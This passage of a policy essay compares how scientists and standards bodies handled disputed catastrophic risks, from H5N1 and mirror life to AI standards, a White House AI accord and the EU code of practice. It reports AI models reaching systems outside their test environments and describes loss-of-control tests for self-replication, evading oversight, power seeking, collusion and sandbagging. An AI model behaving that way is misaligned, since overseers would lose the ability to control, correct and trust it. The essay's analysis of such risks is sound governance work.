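New information had changed some minds. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that Fouchier's revised paper clarified that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka explains that his team had shown the board how few mutations the natural virus would need in a key protein to spread through the air. That finding gives health officials a reason to watch for those mutations, but an attacker could also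 learn from it how little work is needed. The six dissenters could therefore have accepted all the new information and still voted no.

Both teams had already finished their experiments, so the board could advise only on publication, not on whether anyone should have made the viruses.

### Rival scientists and a funding pause

In July 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, researchers split over whether to continue experiments that create potential pandemic viruses. The Cambridge Working Group called for a halt until someone had assessed the risks objectively, and cited Asilomar as a precedent. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential and that laboratories could do it safely under existing rules. Each group attracted hundreds of supporters, including eminent scientists.

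Their estimates were even further apart than those of AI experts. Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory did this work. Fouchier calculated that an accident at his laboratory would lead to onward transmission less than once in 33 billion years. His laboratory had unusually strict precautions, but they can hardly account for a factor of more than three million. The two sides disagreed about which past accidents were relevant and how confidently to assume that safeguards would fail independently. AI experts have far fewer past accidents to use as evidence.

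That October, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause initially halted 21 projects, although NIH later let ten of them continue. NIH commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits, but it did not reconcile the two camps. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a special review before it funded the riskiest projects. The reviewers worked in private, so outsiders couldn't see how they had weighed the disputed estimates.

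The rules have changed repeatedly since then, although the scientists' dispute is about where it was in 2014. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump signed an order that suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline, and NIH meanwhile suspended dozens of studies. American officials have both loosened and tightened the rules, but unlike the changes to the recombinant DNA guidelines, these changes followed laboratory accidents, the politics of the Covid-19 pandemic and a change of president more closely than any finding about the risk.

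### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. It doesn't exist, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic, a warning described in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria, which might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror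 bacteria without strong evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not recommend restricting research on mirror-image molecules.

Some of these scientists had been working towards a mirror cell, and the group wrote that it had initially doubted that the risk was serious. The group included immunologists and ecologists as well as synthetic biologists, the sort of expertise that Fredrickson found missing when the recombinant DNA guidelines were drafted. It also published a technical report of about 300 pages for others to criticise. A warning from people who gave up their own project is more convincing than one from rivals, but a group that forms around a shared conclusion still tends to lose the people it fails to persuade.

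Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. The synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone" agreed it was a bad idea to create the organism (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but scientists disagreed about how early to stop the research leading to it. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, objected that a complete organism was still far off and that broad restrictions could stop useful research.

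That argument continued into 2026. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, and Ireland reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than it might seem. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection would help enforce a ban, but it wouldn't show whether a mirror organism was dangerous.

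Researchers can safely test parts of the claim that mirror bacteria could cause a disaster, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules. The decisive experiment would require the organism itself, as it did for some of the hazards considered at Asilomar. But the recommendation against making mirror bacteria is conditional, so good evidence of safety could loosen it. Agreement was also easier because nobody sells mirror bacteria and the useful products don't require them, so even a scientist who thinks disaster very unlikely gives up little by supporting a ban. Scientists would give up more under a ban on mirror ribosomes, and the consensus does not extend to one.

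### Asilomar as a model for AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, followed the Asilomar model closely. It held an invitation-only AI conference there in 2017, which produced 23 principles, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* observes that AI developers promptly ignored the call, including many who had signed it.

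Berg had an easier job than anyone trying to reach a similar agreement on AI. He had to persuade a small community of biologists who knew one another, mostly worked at universities and relied on a few public funders. Once they agreed, NIH could enforce the result through its grants. The technology also had no practical applications yet. Leading AI developers, by contrast, are companies competing for enormous revenues, and no single funder can discipline them. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that the participants in the 2000 reunion thought the model no longer suited even biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests too strong. It is hard to see how a model that no longer suited genetics then could suit AI now.

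Another difference, according to RAND, is that the biologists broadly agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about what to do. The Asilomar statement supports this, recording that few, if any, participants thought the technique was free of risk. AI researchers are perhaps closer to that position than RAND suggests, since most respondents to the 2023 survey did not dismiss the danger. But a drafting group on AI will probably include people who consider loss of control a fantasy, and it can't claim to speak for the field if it excludes them.

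The biologists could also contain what they feared. They worked with physical material in a limited number of laboratories, and they could breed bacteria that died outside the lab. Nobody has equivalent containment for AI. Developers can isolate a system while they test it, but they make money by connecting it to customers' computers, and anyone who obtains a copy of the software can run it elsewhere. Isolation during testing is also unreliable, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

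Some of the method may still be useful. Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels on the graded levels of laboratory containment, and a committee whose members disagree about a danger could still agree that more capable systems should require stricter precautions. The American experience suggests writing the levels and the procedure for changing them at the same time, and inviting specialists from neighbouring fields before the first draft. For AI, that would mean including specialists in computer security and industrial accidents as well as people who build models.

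Asilomar is a worse guide to involving the public. Blue and Hogan argue that the model leaves the public to accept whatever the experts have decided. Excluding the public also hurt the scientists. After settling the matter among themselves in four days, they spent much of the next four years in hearings, lawsuits and town meetings with the people they had not invited, while the rules they wanted to relax stayed in force.

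## AI standards committees

The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about the hazards but still wrote down which precautions different experiments needed. The main international standards for AI contain nothing comparable. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has produced two standards on managing risk, and a company can follow both without asking whether its systems could cause a catastrophe.

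### A procedure with no list of dangers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to oversee its work on AI. The organisation chooses its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks to those objectives, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and ranks them. After choosing measures against the risks it wants to reduce, it compares those measures with 38 controls in an annex, such as keeping event logs, to see whether it has missed anything. It may leave out a control if it gives a reason. Managers then approve the remaining risk.

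The standard requires a company to look beyond its own interests and assess what its systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. But it doesn't list harms that every company must consider, or set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, provides guidance and contains no requirements. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 suggest objectives to consider, such as fairness and security, and possible sources of risk, such as the degree of automation.

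Suppose two companies develop similar AI agents. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents will escape human control, so it isolates them during testing. The second puts the chance at 0.1%, records why it considers this acceptable, and does nothing more. An auditor checks whether each company followed its own procedure and kept proper records, so both can earn a certificate.

This makes it easy for people who disagree about catastrophe to approve the same text. The worried members get a procedure that can handle the danger they fear, and the sceptics don't have to commit resources to a danger they doubt. The result is an incompletely theorised agreement, in which members agree without sharing the same reasons, but it also leaves open what action to take.

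The drawback is that the standard may change very little. Imagine ten developers who each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If five of them adopt a perfect safeguard, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. But those five were already worried and would probably have adopted the safeguard without a standard. The other five still endanger everyone, including the careful developers' customers.

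The procedure still has some value because it makes a sceptical company put its reasons in writing, and a regulator or court may later ask to see them. The procedure also gives companies a common vocabulary to which a later standard could add specific tests. But a customer would be badly mistaken to take a certificate as evidence that a system could not cause a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the providers' own objectives are. The mismatch with ISO/IEC 23894 helps explain why the European committee, JTC 21, is writing its own risk management standard instead of adopting that one.

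### Work on the most capable models

ETUC's newsletter of November 2025 lists several SC 42 projects that bear on advanced AI: guidance on the risks of generative AI, a specification for red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a framework for reporting incidents, and guidance on human oversight. SC 42 was also planning to amend its basic vocabulary to cover AI agents. None of the titles mentions frontier models (the most capable ones) or loss of control. However, the newsletter covers only work that its contributors thought relevant to civil society, and a document on red teaming could help test for dangerous capabilities even if its title doesn't mention them.

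JTC 21 has had less room for the subject. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, and on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new proposal not directly linked to that request until the committee had dealt with comments from the public enquiry on the requested standards. During the pause, a member couldn't have registered a proposal for a standard on loss of control, however many countries supported it. The board wanted to keep the committee focused on work that was already late, and ETUC's account gives no sign that anyone had catastrophic risk in mind. The pause still excluded such proposals without anyone having to justify the exclusion on its merits.

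Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has unsuccessfully proposed a clause on catastrophic risk in either committee. ETUC's newsletter mentions no such proposal, but it notes that all current projects are confidential, and JTC 21's minutes aren't public. Nobody may have raised the idea, someone may have raised it informally and given up, or a working group may have rejected it for good reasons.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed catastrophic risk more openly. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, advises that if a system presents catastrophic risks, organisations should safely halt its development and deployment until they can manage those risks. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also published draft guidance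 on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

NIST could advise organisations to stop when they face catastrophic risk partly because it writes such guidance itself after taking public comments, so a sceptical company can object but has no vote. However, nobody has to follow the guidance. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company that sees no catastrophic risk will conclude that the advice to stop does not apply to it.

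Since then, the American government has handled frontier models largely outside the standards process. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of its section on deploying these models securely and gave them 60 days to act. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers in early August but declined to publish it.

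Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards have also been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026), and this raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government can get rules quickly this way, but outsiders have even less chance than with JTC 21 to see how it handled experts' disagreements.

### Europe's missed deadlines

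The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on JTC 21's progress, gives the deadline as April 2025, while Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* gives it as August 2025. In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told Kroet that JTC 21's work would extend into 2026, past both dates.

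The Commission then adopted a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards. In September 2025, the presentation to the Council projected the first deliveries for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so the committee might miss the new deadline too.

On 14–16 October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts who were already active finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". If the national bodies approved a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

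CEN and CENELEC said this would preserve an open process, since anyone could still comment during the enquiry. But they said if they skipped the formal vote, they would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. An expert could therefore point out a fault, convince everyone, and still see the faulty text published. This matters most to groups without a vote, such as trade unions.

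The leaders of several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to reinstate the consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. They were in charge of the drafting, so they likely understood the urgency. ETUC reports that the chair of JTC 21 responded with a plan to carry out the decision while taking experts' concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as temporary.

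The decision also strained relations with the international committee. Peter Brown of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the decision, wrote that SC 42 paused "parallel development", the arrangement under which the two committees jointly develop standards. He accused the European bodies of abandoning consensus, which goes too far because national bodies still had to approve each draft. However, the small group took much of the drafting away from the people who would normally have had to agree on it. Brown also reports that some Europeans welcomed the pause because they wanted their standards to follow EU law more closely.

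The drafts were at very different stages when ETUC described them in November 2025.

| Subject of the standard | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Working group still considering requests to change the text |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the committee's leaders and the Commission for a preview |
| Transparency, logging and human oversight | New scope approved, work in progress |
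| Accuracy and robustness | New scope approved, work in progress |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft expected in December |
| Bias | Working draft expected in December |
| Computer vision | Committee draft expected that month |
| Evaluation of language processing | Committee draft out for consultation |
| System logging, led by ISO | International ballot due to open on 18 November |

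The quality management standard has since completed the process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's *Official Journal* had cited it as EN 18286:2026. Companies that follow the standard can now rely on the presumption of compliance. The process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request, even though this draft had caused the least trouble.

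### Disagreement and other causes of delay

Some of these delays came from the timing of the law and of the Commission's request, though critics of consensus could easily blame them on disagreement among members. JTC 21 started work before the law was final, and the Act appeared in the *Official Journal* only in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline. The Commission didn't issue its updated request until the second quarter of 2025, when the original deadline had passed or was about to.

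The procedure itself also takes months. ISO registered the draft on system logging on 17 September 2025, but the three-month ballot could not open until 18 November because of the translation period. A translation period and ballot of similar length would have used up about five of the nine months between the final Act and the first deadline. Even a committee whose members agreed on everything would have struggled to fit redrafting, a formal vote and the Commission's legal assessment into the remaining four.

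The committee also had a heavy workload. According to the presentation to the Council, the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. This fits the shortage of expertise that Commission officials had described. The officials' review in February 2025 also found problems for the committee to correct, a kind of delay that should be expected from effective legal review.

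Disagreement still mattered, and the presentation acknowledged that building consensus took time. A comparison of two drafts suggests that it took longer on risk management than on quality management. The same working group handled both, under the same law and with the same newcomers. It agreed unanimously on the quality management text on 14 October 2025. On risk management, it had only just finished dealing with requests to reconsider the definitions and basic requirements, and was still working through requests about the risk management process.

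A late request from the Commission can't easily explain that difference. Members seem to have found it harder to agree on what counts as a risk and what to do about it than on how a company should organise its paperwork. But this is only one pair of drafts, and risk management may be a harder subject. The content of the requests isn't public, so there is no good reason to think that a dispute about human extinction delayed a standard for hiring software.

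### What the delay did to the law

EU lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date and left companies to work out their duties without standards. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, and the European Ombudsman had asked whether it would consider doing so. Such specifications would have resembled the clumsier rule in the earlier worked example, which gave sceptics a reason to accept a committee's version.

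Instead, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which the duties would start once standards and other support were ready, or at a final cut-off date. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

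*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to systems used for purposes such as hiring and is 16 months later than before. The second applies to AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and is a year later than before. A private committee's missed deadlines helped to postpone these duties, which elected legislators had approved.

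There is a fair case for the postponement. A company that has to redesign a product needs to know what will satisfy the regulator, and wrong guesses hurt small companies most. The fixed dates are also better than the Commission's original idea, which would have rewarded stalling in the working groups until the cut-off.

But fixed dates discourage delay only if people believe they will hold. Members of JTC 21 have seen lawmakers postpone the duties once because the standards were late, so a company that would benefit from another postponement has some incentive to stall. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone has done so.

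### Minimum standards in four months

The United States tried a much faster method. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

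1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

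The first layer refers to several of the dangers that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each company to identify for itself. The signatories were no more united than a standards committee, and *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) observes that they signed despite differences over the scale of the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

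The signatories could agree partly because a run of incidents had made it hard to dismiss unintended access as speculation. Three of them had recently disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord also had few enforceable terms. It created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

In early December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

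It is unclear who will write the minimum standards. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which suggests a joint text. But the word "internal" suggests that each company could write its own, possibly resulting in six different minimums. Neither Mascellino's summary nor the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions a drafting body, a vote or a way to deal with objections. If the six write a joint text and one refuses a strict test for loss of control, the others have no stated way to overrule it. They can drop the test or go ahead without that company.

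The government's own assessment may come too late to inform the companies' standards. On 15 October the White House task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says the task force has 120 days to finish. If that period began on 15 October, it ends around 12 February 2027, almost two weeks after the standards are due.

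Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a more permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The authority would be based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

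The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it answers to a federal regulator. Without similar powers, the authority could do little about a developer that thought the danger imaginary and declined to join. The authority would also start certifying auditors only after the six signatories' deadline for hiring theirs.

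## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The White House accord does not specify exactly which dangers its minimum standards will cover. In Europe, the people drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI had to settle that question. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act "relatively vague" on how they should do so. The duty currently applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, including many well-known language models.

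The independent chairs wrote four versions in eight months. The AI Office published the first on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) followed on 19 December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) came out in March. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third deals with systemic risk.

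### The list in four versions

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
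| Cyber attack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | For "potential consideration" | Companies must consider it |
| Other fundamental rights | Companies "may" add them | Companies "commit to considering" them | For "potential consideration" | Companies must consider them |

The list shrank from six items to five and then to four. Only discrimination was dropped entirely; the chairs folded automated AI research into another item.

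The entry on loss of control changed the most. The first draft had only a single line on the "inability to control powerful autonomous" models and did not explain how anyone would get hurt. The second draft added "threats to public safety" and examples such as evading human oversight. The third added self-replication and resistance to having one's goals changed. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), describes the danger as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Hugging Face had complained that loss of control had no clear definition, and by July 2025 it had one that an evaluator could at least begin to test. The UN panel's definition of September 2026 is very similar.

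The entry on weapons began as "dual-use science risks". From the second draft on, it mentioned "significantly lowering the barriers" for malicious actors, which testers can measure, for example by comparing how far a novice gets with and without the model. The third draft extended the entry from attacks to "attacks or accidents".

On cyber attack, the first draft referred to "vulnerability discovery or exploitation", which ordinary security researchers do every day. The second draft narrowed this to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and that wording remained.

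The first draft's category of manipulation was very broad and included "loss of trust in the media" and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". The second draft focused on issues such as "large-scale election interference", and the third on the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons", including fraud. The final version covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" and again mentions harm to democratic processes.

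The second draft expanded the entry on discrimination to explain how biased models could affect people through automated decisions, but excluded deliberate misuse. The third draft removed the entry and mentioned only "risk to non-discrimination", as one example in a secondary list.

### Risks to assess and risks to consider

That secondary list first appeared in the second draft, which separated "selected" systemic risks from additional ones that companies promised to consider. The third draft sharpened this distinction. Every signatory had to assess the four selected risks, but it had to assess another risk only if it could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

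A company that foresaw a risk in the second group had to assess it, so critics slightly overstated the change when they called the group optional. But the company itself judged whether both conditions applied. The third draft also required risk tiers (defined levels of danger that trigger safeguards) only for the four selected risks.

The chairs' main reason was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and they wanted the list to focus on such risks. They stressed that some of the risks they had left off were serious, but thought that other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. They also didn't want to settle on too small a set of risks while so much was uncertain, and expected companies to add others later.

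Convenience also influenced which risks made the list. The second draft set out the chairs' tests for choosing them, which included whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether existing work, including work by developers, had shown that it could be assessed. These tests are sensible, because a duty protects no one if nobody knows how to carry it out. But they favour dangers that large developers already study, roughly as Hugging Face had suspected.

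### Objections from several directions

In the AI Office's first consultation, held before the code was drafted, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, asked the Office to "segregate actual risk from speculative risk". It supported research into future dangers but wanted companies' duties to focus on harms already observed. It also wanted the code to follow the work of the international AI safety institutes. These two requests conflict because the institutes spend much of their effort on biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control.

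Hugging Face spoke for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. It called loss of control speculative and AI-assisted biological weapons a remote concern, and argued that manipulation depends too much on context to test in a model alone. It said automated AI research was not in itself a risk. It thought the harms from cyber attacks and discrimination were better understood, but still doubted that anyone could measure these risks in a model outside a specific use.

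Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to establish which harms were plausible before anyone fixed a list. It wanted the list to include criminals using AI to search huge amounts of data for leaked secrets. By the time it commented on the third draft, the chairs had removed discrimination, one of the two items Hugging Face had found better grounded, and kept the one it had called speculative. Its comments called the selected risks "a fundamental issue" that would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

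Civil society groups objected to that removal for a different reason. On 18 March, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights. Later that month, 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others answered the chairs' arguments in an open letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

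The groups quoted an online explanation in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by relying on frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to address human rights or images of child sexual abuse. They also rejected the idea that these harms arise mainly when another company builds a product on the model. How a developer trains a model affects its biases, and the company that builds on it may be unable to remove them.

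The Act gives each side some legal support. It defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and ordinary bias is hard to fit into that definition because an outdated model can discriminate as easily as a new one. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, which lawmakers are unlikely to have included if they thought no risk to those rights could qualify. The chairs had a fair reason to doubt that every kind of bias belonged on the main list, but a weaker reason to let companies decide whether to look for it.

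The third draft also weakened duties that matter to people worried about catastrophe. The second had required companies to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. The third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The chairs dropped a fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations, saying that more flexible triggers would avoid unnecessary work. They also stopped asking companies to define their risk tiers on a comparable scale.

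The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on risks from advanced AI, signed the civil society letter. One of its complaints was that outside evaluators would test only for risks a company had already identified. This limit mattered a good deal for discrimination but less for loss of control, which every company that signed the code had to assess anyway. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the four working groups, objected that the draft had "dramatically" limited what companies must disclose and had made fundamental rights optional.

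### Which objections changed the text

The chairs explained many of their changes but didn't say who had asked for them. The feedback form for the first draft of the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) let participants say that a measure should be removed, needed substantial or light editing, or was nearly right. The Office promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders can read only the comments that participants chose to publish, a small fraction of the 354 responses to the first draft and the 336 to the second.

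| Change | What came before it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research stops being a separate risk, December 2024 | Hugging Face said it was not a risk in itself | The chairs gave a very similar reason, without naming anyone |
| "Loss of human oversight" becomes "loss of control" again, March 2025 | Participants found the original label clearer | The chairs attributed the change to this feedback |
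| Only selected risks need tiers, March 2025 | Participants said tiers might not suit other risks | The chairs attributed the change to this feedback |
| Discrimination leaves the main list, March 2025 | The Center for Data Innovation asked the Office not to duplicate existing laws | Sequence only, though the chairs also cited existing laws |
| Companies must examine fundamental rights, July 2025 | Civil society groups and lawmakers protested | Sequence only |

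The last and most important change is that the final text, by Samwald and colleagues, requires every signatory to consider five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must list the risks of each type that its model might pose, analyse them, and decide which are systemic. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

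Suppose a company finds that its model's summaries of job applications favour men. The third draft would have allowed it to decide that this was not specific to advanced capabilities and stop there. The final text still allows that conclusion, but it requires the company to consider the question and describe its process to the AI Office. The civil society groups got only part of what they wanted, because they had asked for these risks to be on the list of systemic risks.

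Their protest very probably helped. The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act made the same complaint in the same month, and the revision addressed it directly. But the chairs also met privately with member states and members of the European Parliament, and may have heard a more persuasive argument in those meetings.

The feedback form may have influenced what the chairs heard. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. They could write up to 2,000 characters in each box about transparency and copyright, but only 500 in each box about the list of systemic risks. Someone who thought loss of control was imaginary had roughly 80 words to explain why, though they could also attach documents.

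### No veto, but a right to refuse

Loss of control stayed on the list through all four versions, although at least one well-known participant thought it did not belong there. The chairs never held a vote, so they could have kept the item even if all 354 respondents had asked them to delete it.

But companies could refuse to sign, and the voluntary code would have achieved very little if no major developer had signed it. The civil society groups feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes a discussion in which one anonymous participant argued for reducing the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

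Campaign groups had no signature to withhold, but they had allies among lawmakers with influence over the Commission's approval. The lawmakers urged Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, to reject the code if it failed to protect fundamental rights. Developers could threaten not to sign, but someone who merely found loss of control far-fetched had no comparable leverage unless they ran an AI company.

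Even a company had limited leverage from threatening not to sign, because the Act would still require it to reduce systemic risks. This may be why the chairs could keep a disputed danger on the list while giving companies more freedom in how they dealt with it. The largest developers were already studying most of the listed risks, so keeping the disputed one on the list added little to their work.

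### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach.

xAI's choice is revealing. It accepted the chapter that requires companies to prepare for loss of control and rejected the ones about paperwork and copyright. Meta's public complaint was also about law rather than the likelihood of catastrophe. People who disagree about AI risk argued at length over the list, but the most prominent refusals seem to have had other causes.

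Companies that didn't sign still have to evaluate their most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. They must show the AI Office that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions than signatories. Even for signatories, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its final text.

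It is less clear whether Meta must assess loss of control, because the list binds only signatories. But in a note in the second draft, the AI Office insisted that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, so it suggested moving the list into its own guidelines. Meta could argue that loss of control is too speculative to qualify as a systemic risk, but it would have to persuade the AI Office, which has accepted a code that treats it as one.

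### How a signatory must assess loss of control

A signatory must treat loss of control as a systemic risk even if its own experts consider it fanciful. Under the final text, it must write scenarios describing how control might fail, test its model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be given in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" but "high" impact.

The tests should cover the model's abilities, such as copying itself, evading oversight and automating AI research. They should also cover its tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other AI systems. Testers must try to prevent "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

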